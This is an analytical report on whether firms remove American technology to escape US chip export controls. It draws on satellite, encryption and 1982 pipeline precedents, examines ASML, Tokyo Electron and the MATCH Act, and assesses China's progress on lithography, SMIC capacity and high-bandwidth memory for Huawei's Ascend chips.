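Suppose a factory has 300 machines, 100 of which derive from listed American technology, and its owner replaces 99 of those 100. Each replacement costs money and may spoil some chips while engineers adjust the new machine, but the factory's chips still meet the "what made it" test because one of the 100 remains.

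*When U.S. Controls Apply to Your Non-U.S. Product* (Wardlaw, 2023) explains that the rule can cover a product even if neither it nor the equipment that made it contains American components. A factory owner would therefore have to search the design history of every essential machine for American know-how, and suppliers may not want to share that history. After what happened to Thales Alenia, which relied on its suppliers' labels, a careful owner would probably want evidence beyond the suppliers' assurances.

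Removing American technology is also harder for chips because the designer usually doesn't own the production line. A satellite manufacturer chooses its own components, but a chip designer depends on TSMC or another manufacturer to remove the American machines. TSMC would have to change a line that its other customers are happy with for the few who want to sell where American law forbids it.

The cost of replacing all American technology is hard to estimate. *A Seismic Shift*, an analysis of the October 2022 controls by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that a self-sufficient chip supply chain would cost a country $1 trillion. That figure is too high for a firm that only wants to avoid American law, since it could still buy suitable machines from Europe and Japan. Money wasn't the only obstacle. In 2023, Reinsch and Benson wrote for the Hinrich Foundation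 that no country could yet develop chips or chipmaking equipment entirely without American technology, though they added that the short run in this industry is only a few years.

Chip firms will probably start designing out American technology later than satellite firms did, though this is an inference and nobody has measured it. The redesign is very expensive and brings no legal benefit until the last American tool is gone, so a chip firm will probably tolerate many blocked sales before starting. Once it has replaced them all, it has a strong reason to keep American tools out, since buying a single one could put the whole line back under US law. American toolmakers might therefore lose very little for years and then lose an entire factory as a customer.

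If this is right, the small number of firms that have stopped using American technology so far is weak evidence about what firms will do later. Two years after the 2022 controls, Reinsch wrote in CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* that their effects on American revenue and on Chinese policy were becoming clear, but that whether they would lead to design-out remained "more of a mystery". The number could be small because design-out starts slowly, or because most firms don't find the rule worth escaping.

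All of this applies to a firm that can still buy American tools and wants to avoid American law. But a Chinese factory that can't get those tools can make more chips with each Chinese machine that works, even if the rest of the line is American.

### Encryption, where leaving was cheap

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. American companies generally had to sell foreign customers browsers with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values, few enough for an attacker to try them all. Foreign firms sold products with 128-bit keys, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys.

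Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used strong encryption, and the foreign products were on average about as good as American ones. Some foreign companies advertised their freedom from American rules. Data Fellows in Finland told customers that its encryption came from Europe and was therefore outside US export regulations. Cybernetica, an Estonian firm, promised software without "back doors", meaning hidden ways for a government to read the data.

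American encryption software was easy to replace because the encryption methods were public. Data Fellows used Triple DES and Blowfish, two methods with American origins. Its programmers could write their own version from the published descriptions, and US controls didn't cover a program written abroad that way. A rule like the one for chips, which depends on how a product was made, would have been much harder to avoid.

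Removing only part of an American product also worked. The German company Brokat, founded in 1994, sold banks software that added 128-bit encryption to connections from American browsers. The banks' customers kept their browsers and replaced only the encryption, which the controls had weakened. An advisory group to the US government reported in 1998 that Brokat had half of the European internet-banking market and had broken into it by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get from Netscape or Microsoft. Even the American companies PGP, RSA and Sun did some of the work abroad. They acquired foreign expertise and kept it overseas, which let them ship from countries with looser rules.

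The count by Hoffman and colleagues doesn't show how much of the increase in foreign encryption products the controls caused. Americans for Computer Privacy, an advocacy group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the study. The researchers found the 149 new products in three weeks, mostly by searching the web, so some of the increase may come from better searching. They also say the expertise already existed in many countries and the growth of the internet was raising demand for encryption everywhere. The Brokat case is better evidence than the total because it is fairly clear why the customers bought the foreign product.

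The US government soon gave way. It announced simpler rules for encryption exports in September 1999 and published them the following January, according to the *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) of the Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS. The announcement came only a few months after the count, so it is hard to say how far foreign firms would have gone in replacing American products under the old rules.

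### The Siberian pipeline, where governments intervened

The pipeline dispute of 1982 is legally closer to the chip controls. After Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981, the Reagan administration stopped American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 it extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms using American technology under licence. The European Community (1982) argued that "goods and technology do not have any nationality" and objected that the new rule covered even goods from European plants based on American technical data. That part of the rule is close to the plant test that BIS applies to chips today.

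The pipeline needed turbines to drive its gas compressors. AEG-Kanis in West Germany, John Brown in Britain and Nuovo Pignone in Italy made the turbines with General Electric's technology. The Congressional Research Service (1982) explained that since the early 1950s American technology licences had included a clause in which the foreign firm agreed to follow US rules on resale. The administration relied on those clauses.

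*Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* (Nephew 2019) recounts that the European companies at first moved to comply. This fits the cost comparison, since they had contracts to deliver, presumably no time to develop a turbine without General Electric, and a lot to lose in the United States. Their governments were angrier. One grievance was that Japan had agreed, at Reagan's request, to keep Komatsu from selling pipelaying machines to the Soviet Union, and ten days later the Commerce Department had licensed Komatsu's American rival, Caterpillar, to sell them there.

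At the end of July, Margaret Thatcher told Parliament that it was wrong for one powerful country to stop firms from fulfilling existing contracts. European governments then formally ordered their companies to ignore the sanctions, and France threatened to requisition the facilities of Dresser-France, an American-owned company, and fill the company's order anyway. The companies delivered, and Washington barred them from trade with the United States. This also hurt their American suppliers, and members of Congress began to consider reversing the penalties. On 13 November Reagan dropped both the original equipment ban and its extension.

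The firms kept the American technology and, on their governments' orders, sold the turbines in defiance of the rule. Keeping the technology no longer had the usual drawbacks, because complying with the rule had become illegal at home.

In August 1982 the European Community warned that companies would question the value of technical links with American firms if Washington could cancel contracts at any time. Nephew reports that American exporters later had more trouble selling to European companies that feared another embargo. In this account, as in the instrument maker's case, the prospect of a ban affected buying decisions, but the account gives no figures and doesn't name a company that switched supplier. The customers in the 1987 survey who wanted non-American suppliers may have been thinking of the pipeline, or they may just have been tired of waiting for licences.

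A government would find it harder to protect a chipmaker in this way. A turbine builder that already had the American parts could finish its order whatever Washington did next, but a chip factory needs constant outside help. CSIS notes that most equipment and service firms supporting TSMC's and Samsung's plants keep staff on site. If the United States cut off a factory for defying its rules, production would probably suffer quickly. Nephew also thought in 2019 that European governments had become less willing to confront Washington over sanctions than they had been in 1982.

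### Conditions that favour design-out

Whether a firm removes American technology probably depends most on whether a comparable substitute exists. A small team of programmers could write a substitute for American encryption software, and many foreign encryption firms appeared. A chip factory would need a substitute for every listed American tool, so good European or Japanese alternatives to most of them aren't enough.

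The blocked market also has to be large enough to pay for the redesign. For Alcatel, that market was about one satellite a year. China's market for chips and chipmaking machines is far bigger, which is the main reason to doubt that chips will simply repeat the satellite story. Reinsch and Benson think a repeat is possible, but they describe the satellite episode as a fall in the American market share from 75% to 25%. Surveys from the time show a much smaller fall, and ITAR explains only part of it.

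Uncertainty about future rules encourages firms to remove American technology early if they can tell what would make them safe. Reducing American content is a sensible precaution when BIS might tighten a content limit. But if BIS might add another version of the foreign direct product rule with a different test, a firm can't be sure what to remove, and waiting may be better.

State support can make up for weakness in the other conditions. A government can pay for the redesign, as ESA did with satellite components. A €40 million grant to the instrument maker would cut its own redesign cost to €20 million, and it should then remove American technology once the risk of a ban reaches about 16%, rather than 32.5%. A government can also guarantee buyers. Hoffman and colleagues report that in January 1999 India's defence research organisation warned that exportable American encryption was too weak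 to rely on, and that another Indian agency replied that it might require the country's financial institutions to buy their security software from India.

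## Are toolmakers in allied countries removing American technology?

Like Alcatel in 2002, ASML and Tokyo Electron are foreign companies with American technology in their products and a large Chinese market that Washington wants to restrict. Both still use the technology. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in the ChinaTalk newsletter of a bill now before Congress, reports that all the machines at issue rely on some of it, from ASML's lithography systems to Tokyo Electron's etchers, which carve the printed patterns into the wafer.

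So neither company has removed all American technology from these machines, though either could have replaced individual parts without outsiders noticing. Most public debate is about what they would do under stricter rules. In *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*, an analysis for the consultancy Capstone, Suri (2026) writes that the bill could force ASML to redesign its products without American inputs and predicts that this would be "extremely challenging", but gives no example of a toolmaker that has begun.

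### What is American about a Dutch machine?

A DUV lithography machine shines laser light through a patterned plate and then through lenses that shrink the image onto a wafer. In an immersion machine, a film of water between the last lens and the wafer allows finer features. The lasers wear out, and an engineer has to replace them. According to ChinaTalk, the usual suppliers are Gigaphoton in Japan and Cymer, which ASML owns. US export law treats the light sources Cymer makes in San Diego as American goods, even though its owner is Dutch.

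The light source may be one of the easier parts to replace, because Gigaphoton already makes a competing one. ASML would presumably still need to test the Japanese lasers in each model and find out whether Gigaphoton could make enough. Switching would also move orders from ASML's own subsidiary to a rival.

American know-how is harder to find and remove than American components. According to an ASML job advertisement quoted by ChinaTalk, engineers who service the company's machines in China need access to technology controlled under the US Export Administration Regulations. Some of what ASML's engineers need to know therefore falls under American law, and it still would if ASML switched to Japanese lasers.

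The ordinary chips in the machines can also be enough to bring the machines under the December 2024 versions of the foreign direct product rule. To avoid this, ASML or Tokyo Electron would need chips from a production line with no American machines, the same problem that chip designers who buy from TSMC face.

### The exemption of December 2024

These tests have affected ASML and Tokyo Electron less than their wording suggests, because the December 2024 rules exempted the Netherlands and Japan. The reason, which Suri quotes, was that such countries were "capable of imposing such controls themselves". Washington had been trying since 2022 to get both governments to match its restrictions, and both had partly done so. Applying American law to their companies anyway would have removed much of the governments' reason to cooperate.

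The exemption depends on the country, not the parts, so neither company can benefit from it by changing suppliers. Dutch law determines whether ASML can send a machine from the Netherlands to China, whatever the machine contains. The Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute in 2019, under heavy American pressure, according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), a report by the Dutch technology news site IO+. An EUV machine with no American parts would have needed the same Dutch permission.

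This differs greatly from the satellite case, where no European law blocked sales and removing the American parts opened the market. While the exemption lasts, removing American technology only protects a toolmaker in case it loses the exemption.

### Narrower rules, especially for repairs

Dutch and Japanese controls differ from American ones. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, written before the 2024 exemption, explains that Japan required licences for 23 types of technology but had no equivalent of the Entity List. The Dutch controls covered few products. Neither country named China as a country of concern or applied its rules to foreigners abroad. CSIS attributes these differences partly to different commercial interests and partly to a different view of the rivalry with China.

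Product controls can still be severe. CSIS expected Japan's restrictions to impede even some Chinese production of older 28-nanometre chips, because Japanese companies had a total or near-total monopoly on the restricted tools. But a Japanese or Dutch toolmaker can generally sell a Chinese plant any machine that isn't on its own government's control list, even if American competitors are barred from supplying that plant. The plant then buys less American equipment, although no toolmaker has redesigned its machines.

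CSIS also pointed out that allied companies could keep trading with China through overseas subsidiaries, since their governments' controls don't apply abroad. This would avoid Dutch or Japanese law without requiring a company to remove any American technology.

The rules for American and allied toolmakers differ most on servicing. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA may not service equipment in China's advanced chip plants, but ASML and Tokyo Electron may, even if they could no longer sell the same machine there. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' plants to calibrate machines and swap parts. Much of a machine's value to its owner depends on this work, which keeps it running.

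American policymakers worry about older DUV machines because Chinese engineers can use them to make advanced chips. They expose the same wafer several times to print finer features than one exposure allows. This costs more and spoils more chips, but IO+ reports that the method lets Huawei produce its Ascend accelerators. Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and they are thought to have over 300 running.

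### The MATCH Act

The bill that would end the exemption is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act. Members of both parties introduced it on 2 April 2026, with a companion bill in the Senate. The original text covered every immersion DUV machine, whatever its performance, along with several kinds of etching and deposition equipment. (Deposition tools lay down the thin films that make up a chip.) It told American officials to seek two things from allied governments:

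- a ban on selling the covered machines anywhere in China, except to existing plants that foreign companies own and run;
- a policy of refusing licences to supply or service equipment at advanced Chinese chip plants and at any plant linked to certain Chinese companies.

"Servicing" included remote help, software updates and training. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt these controls or others with the same practical effect. If they didn't, the US agencies would have to impose controls on the allies' companies, mainly through the foreign direct product rule. The agencies could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps. The Senate version described a diplomatic agreement with positive incentives as the best path to alignment, but ChinaTalk considers the two bills identical in substance.

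The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 22 April by 36 votes to 8, according to wtfvote.us' *MATCH Act*. The amendments narrowed the bill. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that lawmakers dropped a blanket ban on cryogenic etch tools, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures. The rules on servicing changed more. Draft text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), dated two days before the vote, required a licence for servicing at key plants but presumed refusal only for exports to those plants. Freifeld, reporting for Reuters, confirms that servicing applications would no longer face a policy of denial. Sales to barred facilities of SMIC and the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC would still be forbidden.

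By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the annual defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so other bills attached to it have a good chance of becoming law. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the MATCH Act was one of them, that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, and that congressional leaders had already agreed. Faisal also reports that the 150 days and the softer servicing rule survived the negotiations. As of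 5 December the bill wasn't law.

### What ASML could lose

Stanciuc (2026), citing POLITICO in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reports that China supplied nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025. Faisal reports that ASML has told investors to expect about 20% in 2026. A law that Congress hasn't passed can't have caused the decline, which may partly reflect the end of a buying spree by Chinese factories that had stocked up on machines, or faster growth in ASML's sales elsewhere.

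Suri estimates that ASML could lose up to $8 billion of Chinese revenue, and IO+ says up to $9 billion. These figures are best read as ceilings, because the original bill would have let ASML keep supplying existing foreign-owned plants in China, and the amended bill would let it apply for licences to service machines elsewhere. IO+ says the usual estimate of ASML's service revenue in China is $1 billion to $1.5 billion. The share ASML kept would depend on BIS's decisions, which the company would find hard to predict.

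A blocked market of this size could pay for a very expensive redesign, if the redesign really freed ASML to sell there.

### Would removing the technology help?

The American content of ASML's machines would matter only if the Netherlands refused to adopt the controls and the US applied its own restrictions. If the Netherlands adopted the controls, Dutch law would block the sales even if ASML had removed the American technology. Under the original bill, the US agencies could then lift their own restrictions on exports from the Netherlands.

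In that case the original bill gave the agencies two methods. They could restrict what a foreign toolmaker does with essential components already under American jurisdiction, such as Cymer's light sources, though ASML could in principle respond by buying from Gigaphoton. Or they could claim jurisdiction over the machine itself, under definitions that would be very hard to avoid. A foreign machine is covered if it has any controlled American content, if it or the plant that made it is a product of American technology, or if it contains chips that are "presumptively" designed or made with such technology. A scanner with a Japanese laser and no American components would still be covered because of its chips, unless ASML could show that they came from a factory without American equipment.

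The timetable makes a redesign even less attractive. If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026, the 150 days would end on 19 May 2027, and a full extension would move the deadline to 17 August. ASML is unlikely to redesign and test a lithography machine in eight months. The original bill was also set to expire five years after enactment. If a redesign took three years, ASML would benefit for about two years before the law lapsed, though Congress could renew it or BIS could keep similar rules under its other powers.

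By the time a toolmaker removed its American technology, its Chinese customers might already have switched to Chinese tools. Wang (2026), in *China's chip-equipment push starts to weigh on Japanese suppliers*, reports that five large Japanese toolmakers' combined sales to China fell by 12% in the year to March 2026, and attributes this to China's effort to build its own equipment industry. One year's figures may also reflect earlier stockpiling. ChinaTalk considers Chinese etching and deposition tools close to good enough for advanced chips, but Chinese lithography machines well short of that, so the risk is greater for Tokyo Electron than for ASML.

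This bill therefore probably won't lead ASML to try to remove all its American technology. This is less certain for new products, because the company can choose a supplier or research site outside the United States from the start. Such choices could reduce its American content over ten years, even if no single one looked like a move away from American technology.

### The argument in Washington

Supporters of the bill argue that when American rules are stricter than allied ones, China gets the same kind of equipment and repairs from other suppliers, and American firms lose the business for little gain in security. The office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2026), the bill's Senate sponsor, presents the bill as a way to make controls uniform. According to ChinaTalk, Washington gave the Netherlands and Japan time to catch up, and many in Congress think that time has run out.

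FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that has endorsed the bill, calls DUV machines the most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain, because few companies make them and those companies' engineers have to keep servicing them. It argues that ending this servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think the machines would stop working within a year.

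ChinaTalk itself doubts this. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their Chinese service staff locally, and those engineers could join the factories if their employers left. Spare parts would be a bigger problem, but a Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might supply light sources, and unauthorised copies of parts are common in the industry. The estimates of a year or a few years also assume that servicing ends. The amended bill would require licences but set no policy of refusing them, so servicing might continue for some customers, and the bill would probably do less damage to Chinese production than its supporters first hoped.

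The threat to use the foreign direct product rule works only if ASML can't easily escape the rule. Suri judges that removing American technology from its machines would be extremely hard, and the bill's broad definitions also suggest that escape would be difficult. But Suri does not advocate for the bill, and warns that it would force the Dutch and Japanese governments to act against their own leading companies.

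### Objections from allies and from ASML

The Dutch government's main complaint is about who decides, and Stanciuc quotes the foreign ministry as calling extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". The Dutch parliament has also written to American lawmakers, arguing that the restrictions could undermine the technological advantage those lawmakers want to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the MATCH Act "extremely unwise" while visiting Paris, then announced a direct appeal to Congress. The EU trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, also objected on 30 November, insisting that allies must agree on controls between them. His objection is quoted in *U.S. push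 to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) by People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet with an obvious interest in publicising the dispute.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that limiting sales would only make Chinese rivals develop their own tools faster. ASML wants to keep those sales, but the bill's supporters also expect China to replace foreign tools with its own. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's China committee, told the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build up its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. The two men disagree about whether a ban or continued sales would do more to speed this up. The fall in Japanese sales happened under the looser rules, so we can't tell from it what a ban would add.

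The Netherlands could try to protect ASML by ordering it to ignore the American rule, as European governments did with their turbine makers in 1982. ChinaTalk doubts that the allies would go so far, because the 1982 pipeline dispute concerned energy security, while the present one is mainly about company revenue. It also points out that the Netherlands and Japan have tacitly accepted American use of the foreign direct product rule to stop smuggling through other countries. ASML would be badly placed to defy Washington because it needs new light sources for customers everywhere, and the United States could stop Cymer from supplying them.

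### Chinese penalties for obeying American law

China has its own rules against companies that comply with foreign restrictions. On 7 April 2026, five days after the MATCH Act's introduction, China's State Council issued regulations on what it calls unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction. According to People's Daily Online, they entitle China to take countermeasures when such foreign measures violate international law and harm Chinese sovereignty, security or development interests. IO+ reports that under decrees China adopted this year, foreign companies also risk heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

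Suppose ASML has a contract to maintain a Chinese factory's machines and BIS refuses it a licence. ASML may face penalties in China if it stops work, or American fines or the loss of American technology if it continues. IO+ also expects Beijing to respond to the bill more broadly, for example by further limiting exports of critical raw materials to Europe and the United States.

In principle these penalties give ASML more reason to remove American technology, because that technology brings the company under American law. They also give it a reason to prefer a Dutch ban to an American one. A Dutch rule on exports from the Netherlands isn't extraterritorial, so the State Council's regulations might not apply to it. ASML couldn't rely on that, since the threat IO+ describes covers foreign sanctions in general, and Beijing would decide whether a Dutch rule adopted under an American deadline was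 really Dutch.

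## How far has China built a chip supply chain without American technology?

Unlike ASML, which can choose whether to keep its American technology, many Chinese firms have to find substitutes or do without because US rules stop their suppliers from selling to them. Huawei has made considerable progress in replacing foreign parts in its phones. Its Pura 70 series has 33 Chinese components and only 5 foreign ones, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*. This count is weak evidence of similar progress in AI chips, because a single component that nobody in China can make is enough to limit production.

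An accelerator depends on several layers of suppliers, and China's position differs in each:

| Layer | Earlier supplier | Chinese replacement | Foreign input that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | Empyrean, Huawei | The same American software |
| Lithography | ASML | Aishengna | ASML's machines and servicing, chemicals |
| Other factory tools | Applied Materials, Lam, KLA, Tokyo Electron | Naura, AMEC | Tools, parts and servicing from allied countries |
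| Chip factories | TSMC | SMIC | Foreign machines |
| High-bandwidth memory | Samsung, SK Hynix | CXMT, XMC | Stockpiled and smuggled memory |
| Packaging | Chinese and other Asian firms | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian | Bonding machines from Europe |
| Accelerators | Nvidia | Huawei, Cambricon | Whatever the layers above still import |
| Programming software | Nvidia's CUDA | Huawei's CANN | Nvidia systems, mainly for training |

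Much of the last column is Dutch, Japanese or Korean. Much of it is still restricted, either by American law through the foreign direct product rule or by similar controls that allied governments have adopted.

### Design software

American companies still dominate chip design software, and they make a significant part of their sales in China. Reinsch and Junusova's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* describes a slow decline in the American market share as China and South Korea improve their own design tools. China's best-known supplier of these tools outside Huawei is Empyrean, which BIS put on the Entity List in December 2024, according to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*.

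Reinsch and Junusova's paper is the third of four in a CSIS series on design-out. Applied Materials, Onto Innovation and SEMI ESDA, an industry body for design-software firms, funded the paper, and all three would benefit from easier exports. Reinsch and Junusova still conclude that in this layer a shortage of skilled workers and poor enforcement threaten the American economy more than design-out does. The funders had no obvious reason to want that conclusion, which makes it somewhat more believable.

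Poor enforcement may slow China's effort to replace American technology. CSIS points out that people can very likely move chip design software across borders undetected, and a Chinese engineer with a working copy of an American program has less reason to learn a Chinese one.

Chinese designers can build processors on RISC-V, an open alternative to the Arm and Intel instruction sets that companies used to rely on. An instruction set defines the basic commands a processor can carry out. Alibaba's research arm introduced a RISC-V processor, the C930, in February 2025.

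### Printing finer lines than the machine allows

SMIC can't buy EUV machines, so it makes its advanced chips on DUV machines with a workaround called multi-patterning, which prints one layer of a chip in several exposures. DUV light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres and EUV light 13.5, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. Suppose a DUV machine can't print lines less than 80 nanometres apart in one exposure, and a chip needs them 40 nanometres apart. The factory prints lines 1, 3, 5 and so on, shifts the pattern by 40 nanometres, and prints lines 2, 4, 6 and so on in the gaps.

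Every extra exposure takes machine time and has to line up with the earlier ones. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, counts more than 80 lithography steps in a modern 7 nm chip. About a dozen layers are so fine that a DUV machine has to expose them two to four times. If 12 of 80 steps each became four, the total would rise to 116. AEI estimates that Chinese factories need one and a half to two times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC.

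Ruined chips can matter more than the extra time. If each of those 36 extra exposures ruined 1% of the chips, the factory would lose about 30% of them. AEI cites estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's and that its yield, the share of chips that work, may be as low as 20%. A normal commercial factory probably wouldn't accept such costs and yields, but SMIC and Huawei have.

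Chipmakers can use multi-patterning instead of EUV, but they still need good DUV machines, and nearly all of China's come from ASML. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese factories are upgrading their older ASML machines to recover some advanced capacity.

### Chinese lithography machines

In July 2026 Reuters identified a little-known state company, Shanghai Aishengna, as the maker of China's first mass-produced immersion DUV machines. The Reuters report, carried by The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), includes an estimate of about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT are due to receive the first machines. Aishengna has absorbed teams from two earlier lithography firms, Yuliangsheng and SMEE. SMIC had been testing a Yuliangsheng machine since September 2025, according to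 a Tom's Hardware article quoted in Slashdot's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*.

Five machines is a small number to call "mass production", given that Chinese firms bought about 90 immersion machines from ASML in 2024 alone, by AEI's estimate. Reuters' source expects Aishengna's machine to need more testing and considers it far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan analysts, quoted in the same report, pointed out that a factory needs a machine to stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafer runs, which a handful of early units can't demonstrate.

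The latest assessment, *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026), published on 29 October, reaches similar conclusions. It finds that the Chinese immersion machines aren't ready for production and that continued servicing by American and allied companies speeds up China's progress. According to Chiu, China relies on 343 DUV machines for advanced chipmaking. If Aishengna meets its targets, its 25 machines will increase that number by about 7% by the end of 2027, but they will add less to output if they are slower or break down more often than the existing machines.

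Most of these machines' components are domestic, but some critical ones are foreign. Immersion machines also need photoresist, a light-sensitive coating for the wafer. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the type that immersion machines use, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). A factory that replaced all its ASML scanners would still have to stop if foreign resist ran out.

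China is behind its own schedule for building lithography machines. According to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, its 2015 industrial plan called for domestic immersion machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built an EUV prototype but was still years from production.

*ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department told ASML in June it suspected one of the company's EUV machines had reached China. Studying a single machine would be useful, but copying it would be harder because an EUV machine has over 100,000 parts, according to AEI.

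### Etching, deposition and the other tools

Chinese firms have made more progress with etching and deposition machines. Naura sells several kinds of deposition, etching and cleaning tools, and AMEC's etchers compete with Lam Research's. Rhodium Group found that combined sales of China's five largest listed toolmakers grew at an annual rate of at least 30% in each of the nine quarters before December 2024.

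Rhodium nevertheless judged Naura's and AMEC's tools to be significantly behind the leading foreign ones at that time. In 2026, ChinaTalk judged Chinese etching and deposition tools to be close to good enough for advanced chips. This suggests that the gap has narrowed, though the two groups may have applied different standards.

Advanced Chinese factories can still get essential tools, components and servicing from allied countries, as McGuire (2025) told Congress. Americans can also still sell technology, know-how and capital to many of China's toolmakers, according to War on the Rocks. A Chinese-branded tool may therefore still contain American technology, and sales figures for Naura or AMEC probably overstate how much of it these companies have removed.

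### SMIC's advanced capacity

Huawei used to get its best chips from TSMC. CSIS reports that it kept doing so for a while by using shell companies to deceive TSMC into making about 2 million dies for its Ascend 910 series. A die is a single piece of silicon, and an accelerator may contain several. These diverted dies came from a factory full of American machines. Huawei now has to rely mainly on SMIC.

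Node names such as "7 nm" label a manufacturing generation and no longer measure anything on the chip, so transistor density is a better comparison. The research group Epoch AI puts the density of SMIC's best mass-production process at about 113 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips has about 224 million. Epoch expects SMIC to stay at roughly half of TSMC's density through 2030.

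The number of wafers SMIC can process also matters. AEI calculates that an immersion machine running nonstop could make at most 2.4 million exposures a year. The 90 machines bought in 2024 could then make 216 million, enough for about 1.9 million wafers at 116 exposures each. AEI's own estimate is "several million" 7 nm-class wafers, perhaps because other machines can do some of the easier steps. But machines need maintenance, and many of these 90 make memory or older kinds of chips, so SMIC's actual capacity must be far lower.

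Huawei needs far fewer wafers than that. Epoch estimates that it will make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, each with two dies of roughly 400 square millimetres. A standard wafer holds about 143 such dies. Even if only 20% of them worked, Huawei would need about 75,000 wafers for the year, or just over 6,000 a month. On this rough calculation, lithography doesn't seem to be limiting Ascend production at the moment, though a shortage of some other factory tool could still hold SMIC back.

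Huawei has also switched to smaller dies to limit the effect of SMIC's manufacturing defects. Defects are scattered over the wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. In Epoch's example, a 137-square-millimetre phone chip has a 70% yield. With the same density of defects, a die of 665 square millimetres, the size used in last year's Ascend 910C, would have a yield of about 18%, and a die of 400 square millimetres about 35%. The smaller dies give Huawei more working silicon from each wafer, but less in each accelerator.

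### Memory, the present bottleneck

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits next to an accelerator's processor and feeds it data through thousands of tiny wires. Huawei used Samsung's HBM in its Ascend 910B. When BIS restricted HBM in December 2024, no Chinese company could make even that generation of HBM, according to Rhodium Group. Chinese buyers had already stockpiled around 13 million stacks, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up its share this year.

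CXMT is the main Chinese replacement for foreign suppliers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and XMC contributes a smaller amount. Epoch uses estimates by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the best.

Even those estimates may be too optimistic. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet producing HBM in volume, while Huawei was shipping chips with HBM from a supplier it didn't name. That supplier could be CXMT or XMC, or the memory could be foreign.

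Huawei has partly designed around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by selling two versions of the Ascend 950, one for each stage of running a language model. The model first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of calculation. It then writes the answer one small piece at a time, and the chip must reread the model's weights for each piece, so memory speed matters more. The 950PR, for processing prompts, probably uses a cheaper and slower type of memory that CXMT can make in quantity. The 950DT, for writing answers, has HBM and moves data two and a half times as fast.

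Epoch's estimate for 2026 shows how much Huawei still depends on foreign memory. It measures computing power in H100 equivalents, after the Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022:

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Samsung stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
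| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

About 43% of the computing power comes from chips with foreign memory, based on Epoch's figures for the speed and number of each chip. Many of the 910Cs may also contain TSMC dies. Epoch calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative because it infers the quantities from unusual jumps in two Samsung distributors' revenue.

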